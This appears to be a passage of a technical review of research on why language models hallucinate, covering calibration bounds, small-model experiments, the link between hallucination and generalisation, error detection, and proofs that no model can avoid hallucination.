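Kalai and colleagues attribute invented citations to a second source of error, a model that represents a concept poorly. Statisticians call the first source estimation error, which comes from having too little data, and the second approximation error, which comes from using the wrong kind of model and can't be fixed with more data.

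Their clearest example is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the two before it. Give it "She lost it and was completely out of" and it should continue with "her mind". If the sentence begins with "He", it should continue with "his mind". But the trigram model sees only "out of" in both cases and cannot tell them apart. For questions with one right answer among C choices, Kalai and colleagues prove that

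err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

where opt is the lowest marking error that any model of the given type can reach. Here C is 2 and opt is one half, so a trigram model is wrong at least half the time, even if it has read every sentence ever written.

Modern models have subtler versions of this problem. The preprint reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 every time. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, so it doesn't receive each letter separately. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. If the two models had similar training data, as the researchers assume, their answers differ because they handle the task differently.

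The argument for putting citations in this category is mostly by elimination. The titles appeared several times in the training data, and a database built from that data would return them correctly, so missing information is not the problem. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the network may lack capacity, because even a very large network has to encode much more than titles in its weights. Neither paper tests this directly.

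For facts like these, Li and colleagues may well be right that a model should store more firmly what it has read. Kalai and Vempala similarly suggest that changes to pretraining might fix invented references without any post-training. The two camps disagree about facts that the training data does not contain.

### How realistic the assumptions are

The theorem requires δ to be small. Pretraining should keep it small, because a miscalibrated model could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities. Kalai and colleagues formalise this by multiplying the probability of every statement above the threshold by a factor s, then rescaling all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the training loss is p̂(T) − p(T), whose size is δ. If δ is not zero, a small change in s would therefore lower the loss. The argument requires a network flexible enough to make this adjustment,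 which seems a safe assumption for a large one.

The direct evidence is weaker. Both papers cite OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, which was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that rewards a model for good replies. But those tests used multiple-choice questions, and Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their theorem is about a different kind of calibration.

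Real facts are also less arbitrary than the theorem assumes. Twins share a birthday, and a surname gives some indication of where a person grew up. A model can use patterns like these to do better than guessing uniformly. Kalai and Vempala note that when people eat the same lunch every day, a model can learn the habit and hallucinate less.

The older proof allowed some dependence between facts, but it required that no unseen statement be much more likely than the rest. The follow-up paper *Innovation* (2026) points out that without part of that requirement, the error term grows with the size of the training set until the bound guarantees nothing.

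Theorem 3 also assumes that each question has one right answer and one way of writing it. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucination when there are several ways to write a fact. But real questions also allow vaguer answers, and a model that says "sometime in autumn" has a much better chance of being right than one that names a day. Theorem 1 does allow for many valid answers, but its bound weakens as |V|/|E| grows. For a true-or-false question, with one answer of each kind, that term is 1 and the bound is useless, though the theorem about C choices covers that case. For long answers, a biography with one wrong date counts as an error, the same as one that is entirely invented.

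The bound assumes error-free training data. Real text contains many mistakes and models repeat them, so actual error rates should be higher than the bound.

Kalai and colleagues also assume that users ask each question as often as it comes up in the training text, and they again say that error rates may be even higher when the assumption fails. That claim seems less safe here, because if users ask mostly about famous people, fewer of their questions will concern facts missing from the training data, and the error rate could easily be lower. Kalai and Vempala were more cautious in the earlier paper, conceding that real-world messiness might reduce the minimum rate of hallucination, for example because documents contain many facts rather than one.

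### Why the bound does not apply to a model that abstains

It is tempting to think that developers could solve the problem by adding plenty of "I don't know" to the training text. The theory implies that this would not be enough. Suppose the training text answers 70% of questions about birthdays and says "I don't know" to the other 30%. A calibrated model copies those proportions. Asked about a stranger, it abstains 30% of the time and spreads the other 70% over 365 dates. There are now two valid replies, the right date and the abstention, so Theorem 1 gives

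err ≥ 0.7 − 2/364 − 0 ≈ 0.695

The true error is 0.7 × 364/365, or about 0.698. The model matches the rate of abstention in its training text, but it should abstain whenever it lacks the answer.

Now suppose that post-training makes the model always abstain when asked about a stranger. Its error falls to zero. The model now gives "I don't know" a probability of 1, while the training text gives it 0.3, so δ has risen to 0.7. The right-hand side becomes 0.7 − 0.005 − 0.7 = −0.005, so the theorem still holds, but any error rate, including zero, now satisfies it.

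For this reason, the preprint describes hallucination as inevitable "only for base models", meaning models that have only been pretrained. As a counterexample, it describes a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. Kalai and Vempala also warned readers, despite their paper's title, not to take their result to mean that hallucination is inevitable.

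Kalai and colleagues even say that a well-behaved chatbot *should* be poorly calibrated. They mean only that the frequencies of its replies no longer match those in the training text. Such a model could still report its own confidence accurately.

In the toy case, the developer would not need post-training if the system always picked the most probable complete reply. For a question that the model has seen, the right answer has a probability of 0.7 and "I don't know" has 0.3, so the system would answer. For a stranger, no single date has a probability above 0.002, so the system would say "I don't know". But real systems pick one token at a time. If every reply that gives a date begins with "She was born on", that opening has a probability of 0.7 even for a stranger, and a system that starts with it then has to give a date.

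The theorems therefore explain why pretrained models hallucinate, but not why chatbots still do so after post-training. Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of hallucination on tests that mark "I don't know" as wrong, which is a separate argument about incentives.

### Testing the theory on small models

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) was the first paper to test experimentally how singletons, miscalibration and hallucination are related. "Monofact" is Kalai and Vempala's word for a singleton, a fact that appears once. The paper was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in February 2026, and Kalai and Vempala reviewed it for the journal.

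Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, which choose each item by looking only at the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and had it generate 10,000 new ones. They varied the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by changing how unevenly the training records repeated. As the singleton rate rose, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

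That is only half as steep as expected from the singleton rate alone, but it does not contradict the theory, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. Miao and Kearns did not test the inequality strictly, however, because they found that the exact relationship varied a lot with the model and the data. Bigram models are also a slightly awkward test. They use only the last item to predict the next, so they can join the first half of one film's record to the second half of another's. The trigram model has the same problem, which is unrelated to missing facts.

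Miao and Kearns next fine-tuned four small transformers, the type of network behind modern chatbots, on made-up biographies. Two were versions of Google's T5 and two were versions of OpenAI's GPT-2. Each biography gave a name, birth date, home town, college, degree subject, job and employer. Again, models trained on data with fewer singletons hallucinated less and learned faster.

Miao and Kearns then tried making calibration worse. They trained the smallest T5 model normally for two-thirds of its training, on data with a singleton rate of about 28%. For the last third, they repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times each. Hallucination fell by roughly 40%. This gives some support to Li and colleagues' suspicion that removing duplicates from training data increases hallucination.

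Miao and Kearns think repetition reduced hallucination by making the model overconfident about a small group of facts, so that it generated them more often and doubtful material less often. This explanation is consistent with the theorem, which allows hallucination to fall when miscalibration rises. Repetition supplied no missing facts, since every repeated example was already in the data.

The 40% figure does not hold for the two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots. In those models, repeating examples late in training made hallucination worse, and repeating them at the start reduced it by only 8% to 10%. Doing both made little or no difference in any of the four models. Miao and Kearns suggest that the reversal is related to how the two designs process text, but they do not test this.

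Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in biographies that the model generated without being asked about a particular person. They separately tested whether it could complete prompts such as a named person's birthday. After the repetition began, accuracy on those prompts stayed roughly the same, whereas under ordinary training it kept slowly improving. The model seems to have hallucinated less largely by writing more about the facts it had learned best, which would not help a user who wants to know a particular person's birthday. Miao and Kearns also warn that the model might bring up the repeated facts too often.

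## The case that hallucination and generalisation come from the same mechanism

Kalai and Vempala's theorems concern arbitrary facts, where a model that lacks the answer can only guess. But for most missing facts, the training data contains some clues. A model trained on text saying that Alice lives in Paris can guess that she speaks French and usually be right, but it will often be wrong if it also guesses that she was born there.

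Some researchers think that the same process produces generalisation and hallucination. In their view, the model fills each gap with whatever fits the patterns it has learned, and people call the result generalisation if it is true and hallucination if it is false. If they are right, training that removes hallucination might also remove generalisation.

### Filling in a table

*'Generalization is hallucination' through the lens of tensor completions* (Wong, 2025) gives the simplest version of this view. If every sentence in a corpus has three words, you can store the corpus in a cube of numbers with one axis for each word position, where each cell holds the number of times a particular sentence occurs. This cube is a tensor, which is a table with any number of axes.

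Training constrains only part of the cube. If some sentences in the corpus begin "Jack Jill", the model learns what comes next. If none begin "Jack John", training does not determine what should follow, but the model still gives every possible next word a probability, so its predictions fill the whole cube. Wong calls the filled cube a completion, and calls a sentence an artifact if it is missing from the corpus but the model predicts its last word with high probability.

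Suppose the corpus contains "Jack Jill siblings" and "Jane John siblings". The slice of the cube for sentences ending in "siblings" is an ordinary table with two known cells and two blanks:

| First word | Second word: Jill | Second word: John |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | 1 | x |
| Jane | y | 1 |

The simplest way to fill a table is to give each row and each column one number, and to make every cell the product of its row's number and its column's. Mathematicians say that such a table has rank 1. Let the row numbers be a and b, and the column numbers c and d. The known cells require ac = 1 and bd = 1. The blanks are x = ad and y = bc, so

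xy = (ad)(bc) = (ac)(bd) = 1

Neither blank can be zero. If they are equal and positive, both are 1, and the completed table is as definite about Jack and John as it is about the pairs in the corpus, even though Jack and John might be father and son.

Now suppose the corpus contains "mouse eats cheese" and "mice eat cheese" instead. The table and the algebra are the same, and filling in the blanks now completes "mouse eat" and "mice eats" with "cheese". The grammar is bad, but a user who typed either opening would probably be happy with the answer. So the same calculation gives a useful generalisation about mice and a possible hallucination about Jack, and the only difference is in the facts about mice and families.

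A table of rank 2, the sum of two rank-1 tables, could leave both blanks at zero, so artifacts should be more common in models with less room. Wong trained 165 tiny transformers on the same 29 three-word sentences, and the smaller ones did produce more artifacts. But even the larger ones produced more than ten times as many artifacts as there were training sentences, so a lack of room is not the only cause. Wong also trained one small design on 400 random datasets, and the artifacts outnumbered the training sentences by a factor of 5 to 20.

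These counts include openings that nobody would type, so they do not show how often a chatbot would be wrong. Wong acknowledges that the trend may not hold in large models, whose cubes are far too big to compute. The model also leaves out some hallucinations, such as errors that a system copies from its training text.

Wong concedes that the slogan in the title is "in some sense vacuously true" if "generalisation" and "hallucination" both just mean predictions outside the training set. To be interesting, it needs a mechanism and a prediction. Wong predicts, for example, that a model that fits its training data too closely will produce fewer artifacts but also do worse on new data. Wong has not tested this, but if it is true, Li and colleagues' remedy of training to near-zero loss could remove true guesses along with false ones.

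### Teaching models rules that aren't true

In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for a shared mechanism in real language models. They studied out-of-context reasoning, in which a model draws a conclusion from facts it learned in training rather than from the prompt.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five models on facts about 100 made-up people. In one version, each person lived in one of five cities, and each city was paired with a language. For every city, the training data gave both the city and language of four people, but only the city of the other 16. The researchers then tested whether the models could supply the missing languages.

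The first version paired cities with their real languages, so a model that extended the rule was drawing a valid inference. The other four used rules with no basis in fact. One shuffled the languages, so that people in Paris spoke Mandarin. Another linked countries to programming languages, so that people born in Brazil coded in Assembly.

The table gives the average rank, among ten candidates, of the answer that the rule implies. An average of 0 means the model always put that answer first. Picking at random from the five candidates of the right kind would give an average of 2.

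| Model | City and real language | City and wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and disliked colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

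Every model extended the true rule almost perfectly. Most also extended the false rules to some degree, and Gemma extended the one about programming languages nearly every time, after only four examples per country. But Qwen did worse than random guessing on two of the false rules, and OLMo did barely better than random guessing on the one about colours.

These figures are also closer to a best case than a typical one. The effect depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Huang and colleagues tried six rates for each model and rule, and reported results for the one with the strongest effect.

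They repeated the test with 500 real people, randomly pairing ten birthplaces with ten sports. The sport implied by the rule had an average rank between 0.68 and 3.30, compared with 4.5 expected by chance. Llama's result varied too much between runs to support a conclusion.

It's debatable whether all of these answers are hallucinations. If you know which programming language four Brazilians use, and all four use Assembly, it is reasonable to guess that a fifth does too. The mistake is being confident in that guess, because people know that birthplace doesn't determine which programming language someone uses. The models seem to encode some of this knowledge too, since they learned the true rule more easily than the false ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that the true rule was easier to learn because it agreed with what the models had learned in pretraining.

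### Why gradient descent fills the gap

To explain the effect, Huang and colleagues studied a single-layer transformer, which multiplies two weight matrices called the output and value matrices. They trained one version that kept these matrices separate, as real transformers do, and another that replaced them with a single combined matrix. Both versions can represent the same functions and both reached zero training loss, but only the one with separate matrices extended the rule to new people.

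The difference comes from gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the loss. When many settings of the weights fit the data, it tends towards some over others. With a combined matrix, it favours a small Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With separate matrices, it favours a small nuclear norm. To calculate that norm, you split the matrix into rank-1 patterns at right angles to one another and add up their strengths.

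A two-by-two table, much simpler than their model, shows why this matters:

| Person | Lives in Paris | Codes in Java |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | x |

The Frobenius norm of this table is √(3 + x²), which is smallest when x = 0, so a procedure that minimises it leaves the blank empty. For x between 0 and 1, the nuclear norm is √(x² − 2x + 5), which falls from about 2.24 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 1, where one pattern accounts for the whole table. A procedure that minimises the nuclear norm therefore sets x to 1, which means that Raul codes in Java.

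Huang and colleagues prove a version of this for their single layer. Suppose that for each rule, the training data gives both facts about m_train people and only the first fact about m_test people. Scale the scores so that every correct answer in the training data beats its rivals by at least 1. Under some technical conditions, the implied answer for each remaining person then beats its rivals by at least

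min(√(m_train / m_test), 1)

When the training data includes both facts for four people and only one fact for 16, the lead over the other possible implications is at least 0.5. It is positive even if only one person per rule appears with both facts. The formula doesn't depend on whether one fact causes the other, so the layer learns true and false rules in the same way. With the combined matrix, the lead is exactly zero.

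This is good evidence for a shared mechanism in one simple network. The proof holds the layer's attention to each word fixed and does not cover networks with many layers.

### Common associations that displace rarer ones

No facts about the made-up people contradicted the rule. Real training data usually contains exceptions, and a strong pattern can override those too. Zhang, Li and colleagues (not the group behind the randomisation test) called this knowledge overshadowing in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024). When a prompt contains two conditions, the model answers much as if it contained only the more common one. Asked for outstanding female AI scientists, OLMo-7B included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men.

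Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned several models on data in which one condition was 10 to 100 times as common as its rival. They then measured how often a model gave the common answer to the rare question, divided by how often it gave that answer to the common question. These are the percentages for the seven-billion-weight Llama 2:

| Task | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When an event happened | 45.7 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 70.5 |
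| Where an event happened | 51.2 | 59.4 | 67.8 | 74.4 |
| A person's gender | 57.8 | 60.3 | 63.2 | 68.2 |
| Questions containing "not" | 72.7 | 76.8 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Random strings of tokens | 78.5 | 86.2 | 96.3 | 100.0 |

The rate rose with the imbalance on every task. Zhang and colleagues also report that larger models did worse, but the evidence is thin. Much of it compares models from different families. Within one family, Pythia, the average rate on random strings was 77.3% for the smallest model and 82.1% for a model more than 17 times as large, and it hardly changed among the sizes in between.

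They interpret overshadowing as generalisation that goes too far. In their experiments, overshadowing increased when different training examples pushed the weights in more similar directions, which is a sign that a network is learning a shared pattern. This fits the view that hallucination and generalisation come from the same mechanism. But the rare facts were in the training data, so a model that had memorised them would have answered correctly. Overshadowing is therefore also consistent with Li and colleagues' diagnosis of unfinished memorisation.

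Some of the errors could be avoided without further training. Zhang and colleagues compared a model's predictions with and without the words it seemed to be ignoring, and marked down answers that were just as likely without them. On questions about when an event happened, at a ratio of 25 to 1, this cut Llama 2's hallucination rate from 50.4% to 31.4%. The model must have stored something about the rare condition that it did not use in its ordinary answers.

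### Errors by models that know the facts

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong et al., July 2026) tested this last possibility on much stronger models. Each of its 2,925 questions describes a scientist and offers two similar candidates, with one fact that rules out the wrong one. In the paper's example, most of the description fits both Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, but it also says that the person did not formulate special relativity. A model that associates relativity with Einstein may overlook the "not" and pick him.

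Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 Chat. When Hu and colleagues supplied profiles of both scientists, the highest rate fell to 3.4%, and six of the eight model settings made no errors.

They also asked about the decisive fact directly, with one question for each candidate. Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a setting that limits its reasoning, answered both questions correctly in 76% of cases. It still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases, and these mistakes made up 61% of all its errors. Missing knowledge can't fully explain them.

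A second set of 500 questions included the decisive information in the prompt and required no specialist knowledge. A typical problem of this kind is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Walking is the usual advice for short distances, but you need to bring the car. Claude made errors on 16.2% of the questions, GPT-5.2 on 8.8%, Gemini on 3.6% and DeepSeek on 36.4%.

In Hu and colleagues' theory of hallucination, the weight a model gives to a misleading association relative to the correct one depends on how often each appeared in pretraining. But the proof assumes that the prompt does not change this balance, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Hu and colleagues say that the assumption suits cues that rarely appeared together in training, and that a model with more relevant experience may avoid the error.

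Their own data also count against a simple version of the theory. If models just preferred names they had seen often, they would make more errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. In all eight settings, they made fewer. For Claude on the low setting, the error rate was 17.4% when the wrong candidate was more famous and 34.2% otherwise. Hu and colleagues conclude that the harmful associations are more specific, such as a link between a person and a prize, but they cannot check this because the training data is secret. (Gemini's low error rates on the scientists also need some caution, because Gemini helped to write those questions.)

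### Whether a shared mechanism forces a trade-off

Wong warns that efforts to reduce hallucination may harm generalisation. If one process produces both, it is tempting to go further and conclude that nobody can have less of one without less of the other. This does not follow. (Formal trade-offs between validity and breadth need separate arguments.)

The algebra about Jack and John shows that you can't use the numbers in the table to tell a true guess from a false one. But a system could still tell a guess from a fact it has read if it kept a second table that marks every sentence in the corpus. It would then say that Jack and John may be siblings, but that it inferred this, so it wouldn't be confidently stating a falsehood even if the guess were wrong. It would still complete "mice eats" with "cheese", so it would lose no generalisations.

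A language model has no such table of ticks, so any label has to come from its confidence, its internal activity or some outside record. The first two work only some of the time. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested two models on 12,293 factual prompts and sorted the wrong answers into two kinds. Associated hallucinations depend strongly on what the model has learned about the subject, as when it says Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city he is closely linked with. Unassociated hallucinations do not, as when it invents a birthplace for someone it knows nothing about.

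For Llama 3, methods that look for signs of error scored 0.86 to 0.93 at separating unassociated hallucinations from correct answers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They scored only 0.48 to 0.69 for associated hallucinations, because the model's internal activity looked much the same as when it recalled a real fact. When the model was trained to refuse, its refusal rate was 82% for unassociated hallucinations and 33% for associated ones.

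About 84% of Llama 3's wrong answers were of the unassociated kind, so most of its errors were fairly easy to detect. The share was lower for well-known subjects, which people probably ask about more. The errors that are hard to detect also fit the theory of a shared mechanism best.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, found the same weakness when they controlled the associations. They trained small models on made-up people whose surnames predicted facts such as their birthplace, and varied how reliable the prediction was. When surnames predicted nothing, some detection methods caught invented answers well. When surnames determined the facts 90% of the time, most methods failed. A guess that is right nine times in ten deserves a good deal of confidence, but the model is wrong to present it as certain.

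Wang and colleagues also argue theoretically for a trade-off. In a simplified setting, they prove that any learner of a certain type that generalises well must rely on such correlations, and will therefore be overconfident about some facts it has never seen. A learner that only memorises avoids this overconfidence because it responds only to its training examples. Its invented answers are therefore trivial to detect, but it can hardly generalise.

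This constrains a single learner that can rely only on its own confidence. But a system can contain both kinds of learner, using one to answer and the other to check whether the answer was in the training data. The check would be difficult at the scale of the web, where the same fact appears in many wordings.

Hu and colleagues' results suggest that an outside record can make a model's errors much easier to detect. On their questions about scientists, methods that relied on the answering model's own outputs and internal activity scored between 0.53 and 0.66 at detecting errors, while a checker that could read both scientists' profiles scored 0.99. The comparison is hardly fair, because the checker had the relevant facts, but it shows that errors that are hard to distinguish from knowledge using the model alone can be easy to catch with an outside record.

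## Proofs that no model can avoid it, and the replies to them

Some computer scientists claim to have proved that every possible language model hallucinates. If they are right in the sense that matters to users, no theory of generalisation could eliminate hallucination. But the proofs depend on the definition of hallucination and on which questions are included, and later papers have reached much more hopeful conclusions in almost the same setting.

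A toy problem makes the results easier to compare. Someone picks a set of whole numbers and keeps it secret. A model sees some of the numbers in the set and must then answer questions such as "Is 5 in the set?" The hidden set represents the truth, and a wrong "yes" or "no" is a hallucination.

### The diagonal argument

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, adapted a method that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They treat a model as a computer program that takes a question and always finishes with an answer. In the toy problem, the argument goes like this:

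1. List the models. Every program is a finite piece of text, so a computer can list all the models that work within a certain kind of time limit, as existing models do. A model changes during training, so each stage of its training gets its own place in the list.
2. List the questions: "Is 1 in the set?", "Is 2 in the set?" and so on.
3. Find model 1's answer to question 1, model 2's answer to question 2, and so on.
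4. Choose the hidden set so that every one of those answers is wrong.

Suppose the first five models each follow a simple rule. The answers from step 3 are in bold:

| Model's rule | 1? | 2? | 3? | 4? | 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Even numbers | **no** | yes | no | yes | no |
| 2. Prime numbers | no | **yes** | yes | no | yes |
| 3. Square numbers | yes | no | **no** | yes | no |
| 4. Every number | yes | yes | yes | **yes** | yes |
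| 5. Odd numbers | yes | no | yes | no | **yes** |
| The hidden set | yes | no | yes | no | no |

Model 5 gets the first four questions right, but the construction then leaves 5 out of the set. Every later model on the list fails in the same way, on the question with its own number. More training doesn't help, because the list already includes the later stages of training. Having a second model check the first doesn't help either, because the pair is just another program.

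Xu and colleagues also prove that each model can be made to fail infinitely often. For questions with many possible answers, they number the models and questions, and choose the right answer to question n so that it differs from the answers of the first n models. For example, the right answer to question 5 differs from the answers of the first five models. Model 5 is therefore wrong on question 5 and every question after it.

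When the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", two models that disagree use up both, so the proof has to contradict one model at a time. Taking the models in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on would contradict every model infinitely often. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) attempt a proof of this kind in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, a survey that calls hallucination-free models "mathematically impossible", but they mistakenly pick the model for question k by taking the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so their construction guarantees only one error per model.

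The diagonal argument rules out eliminating hallucination only in the strictest sense, in which a model makes no error on any possible input. Xu and colleagues define a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, it fails to give the single right answer to at least one question.

The argument also starts with a list of models and then constructs a truth that contradicts them. This shows that for any such list there is some possible world in which every model fails, but not that we live in that world. Xu and colleagues say the result must carry over to the real world because their formal world is part of it. This doesn't follow, because a model that would fail in a world built to contradict it might still be right about ours.

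Mohsin and colleagues include another argument that avoids this problem, because its hidden set is defined without reference to the models. The set consists of every number n for which the nth computer program eventually stops running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer every question about this set correctly, so a model forced to say "yes" or "no" must be wrong infinitely often. If it made only finitely many mistakes, you could correct them with a list, and the corrected program would do what Turing proved impossible.

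Xu and colleagues also describe tasks that a program could do in principle but that take too long. A model whose running time grows only moderately with the length of the question cannot write out every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet, because there are 2ⁿ of them, which is more than a trillion when n = 40. Failing to finish the list is an error under their definition, but an unfinished list is hardly a plausible and confident falsehood.

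Their definition treats "I don't know" as an error too, since it differs from the right answer. They reply that a model may decline as many questions as it likes, but once it answers one outside its training data, there is some world in which that answer is wrong. This is true, but again they choose the world after the model has answered. They also accept that their theorem doesn't apply to a model that gets information about the truth from outside its training examples, such as from a search engine or a database.

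### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it by constructing a single world in which every computable model makes infinitely many errors. They then prove that in any world, including that one, developers can make the probability of an error as small as they like.

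These results are compatible because an infinite set of questions can make up a tiny share of the questions that people ask. Suppose users ask about the number 1 half the time, about 2 a quarter of the time, about 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that knows the answers for 1 to 10 and is wrong about every larger number makes infinitely many errors, but its error rate is 1 in 1,024. If it learns the next ten answers, the rate falls to about one in a million.

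According to the theorem, there is a training method that, given enough data, will almost certainly produce a model whose probability of hallucinating is below any level you choose. The same method works whatever the truth is and whatever people ask. The training answers must be acceptable, and the training questions must be drawn independently from the same source as the users' questions. To know in advance how much data is enough, you also need some idea of how long the questions are likely to be.

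The method in the proof is rote learning. The program stores each question with its answer and returns a blank for any question it hasn't seen. With an alphabet of 27 characters and questions of up to 20 characters, Suzuki and colleagues' formula requires more than 10³⁰ examples. They also prove that no method can avoid this exponential growth in data without assuming something about language, because otherwise the answer to one question might give no information about the answer to another.

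Suzuki and colleagues don't suggest that anyone should build this program. They claim that if a real model hallucinates often, the cause must be its data or its training method, because the diagonal argument cannot explain a high error rate. That seems right, but it offers little practical comfort, since their result depends mainly on the assumption of enough data. The singleton bound concerns questions that the training data has missed, and they assume so much data that such questions become rare.

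Their definition also counts the rote learner's blanks as hallucinations. If you count them as abstentions instead, the rote learner never gives a false answer, and neither does Kalai and colleagues' program with a fixed list of answers. More data only increases the share of questions the rote learner answers.

### When the future differs from the training data

Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, challenges the assumption that training questions and users' questions come from the same source. He thinks hallucination is inevitable but doesn't think the diagonal argument shows it, and he makes three objections to that argument.

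He first objects that not every error is a hallucination. He imagines a tester who asks a model what 1 + 1 is and rejects the answer 2 in favour of 3. Once the model has learned to say 3, the tester insists on 4. Any learner would fail such a test. This is a fair complaint about contrived worlds, but the tester keeps changing the answer, while the hidden set in the diagonal argument stays fixed.

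His second objection is that real questions and answers have limited lengths, so there are only finitely many of them. In principle, a training set could include them all, and the model would then make no errors. This defeats the claim about infinitely many errors, but Suzuki and colleagues' formula shows that the number of questions and answers can still be far too large to collect.

Finally, he points out that most questions have several acceptable answers, and that "I don't know" is not simply a wrong one. For chatbots, which can abstain, this is the most important objection. Suzuki and colleagues allow several acceptable answers in their definition, but their inevitability proof still uses a world in which each question has only one.

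Bowen Xu distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. Suppose a model has read that 2, 4 and 6 are in the hidden set. If it denies that 4 is in the set, the error is false memorisation. Developers can correct this because the model has only a finite number of past examples to get right. If it says that 8 is in the set when the set stops at 6, the error is false generalisation. The examples fitted both "all even numbers" and "even numbers up to 6", so they did not show which was right. Developers can add the correct answer for 8 to the training data, but the same problem can arise with another number.

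He argues that false generalisation is inevitable in an "open world", where a system faces an unlimited range of tasks and the future need not resemble the past. He cites David Hume, who argued that past experience never makes a prediction certain, and Bertrand Russell's story of a turkey that is fed at the same time every day and expects to be fed again on the day it is slaughtered. He also uses a version of the "no free lunch" theorem, in which you cannot say that one way of generalising from the data is better than another without some assumption about which cases will come up.

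Most of this argument is the old problem of induction, that a learner can't be certain of its generalisations. For hallucination to be inevitable, the learner must also be wrong at some point and state the error with confidence. Over an unlimited range of tasks, it will probably make an error eventually, but the argument doesn't establish how often. The bigger problem is confidence, because a turkey that says "I'll probably be fed tomorrow" can predict badly without confidently stating a falsehood.

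Bowen Xu does consider "I don't know", but only as a reply to everything outside the model's records. He says that we would want a system that knows x × 2 = x + x to work out 1 × 2 for itself. That is a good reason not to abstain from every inference, but it doesn't show that a model can't infer some things, hedge on others and decline the rest. (He adds that a detector trained to catch false answers would have to generalise too.)

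His classification has further problems. He counts errors due to a changed environment as outdated knowledge, not hallucinations, such as naming Chang'an, a former capital of China, as the present one. But the turkey's mistake looks like this kind of error, because its rule was right until the farmer's routine changed. He also describes false generalisation as failing to give an answer that a person could have inferred. An invented birthday for a stranger then belongs to neither type, since the date was not in the training data and nobody could have inferred it.

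He does accept that hallucination can become rare or negligible when the tasks and conditions are narrow enough. His disagreement with Suzuki and colleagues is therefore mainly about whether the training data is a good guide to future questions, which depends on how the model is used. Answering questions about a fixed product catalogue comes close to satisfying their assumption, but exploring an unfamiliar planet, one of his examples, does not.

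### How much a system must leave unanswered

A program that always abstains makes no errors, so the question is how many correct answers a system must give up to avoid false ones. In *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, Imamura (2026) studies systems that reply "yes", "no" or "abstain" to every question and are never wrong. He shows that on some subjects, such a system must abstain even on some questions whose answers a computer could eventually confirm.

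A standard example from the theory of computation fits the toy problem. Every computer program has a number and runs with that number as its input. Group Y contains the numbers of the programs that print "yes" and stop, and group N contains the numbers of those that print "no" and stop. The remaining programs print something else or run forever. The hidden set contains every number that is not in group Y, so the right answer to "Is n in the set?" is "no" for group Y and "yes" for group N.

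Suppose that a system F is never wrong and never abstains on a number from either group. You can use it to build another program, G, which prints "yes" when F replies "yes", and prints "no" when F replies "no" or abstains. G has a number too, g, and you can run G on it:

- If G prints "yes", then g is in group Y and the right answer is "no". F must reply "no", so G prints "no".
- If G prints "no", then g is in group N and the right answer is "yes". F must reply "yes", so G prints "yes".

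Both cases lead to a contradiction, so F cannot exist. Any system that is never wrong must therefore abstain on infinitely many of these numbers, because if it abstained on only finitely many, a list of the missing answers could fill the gaps.

You could find the answers to these questions by running the program and waiting for it to print something, but you don't know how long to wait or whether the program will ever stop. Imamura notes that a system could give the right answer for every number in both groups if it were allowed to run forever on numbers in neither group. A system that must always reply has to stop waiting at some point, and will sometimes do so too early.

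Imamura's own example is formal arithmetic. In a standard theory of arithmetic, some sentences are provable, some are refutable and some are neither. A system that is never wrong must abstain on some sentences that the theory can prove or refute. The result doesn't apply to simpler theories such as Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but not multiplication, and where an algorithm can settle every question. That algorithm may still be too slow to use. Xu and colleagues list Presburger arithmetic among the tasks beyond existing models because the time it needs grows so quickly.

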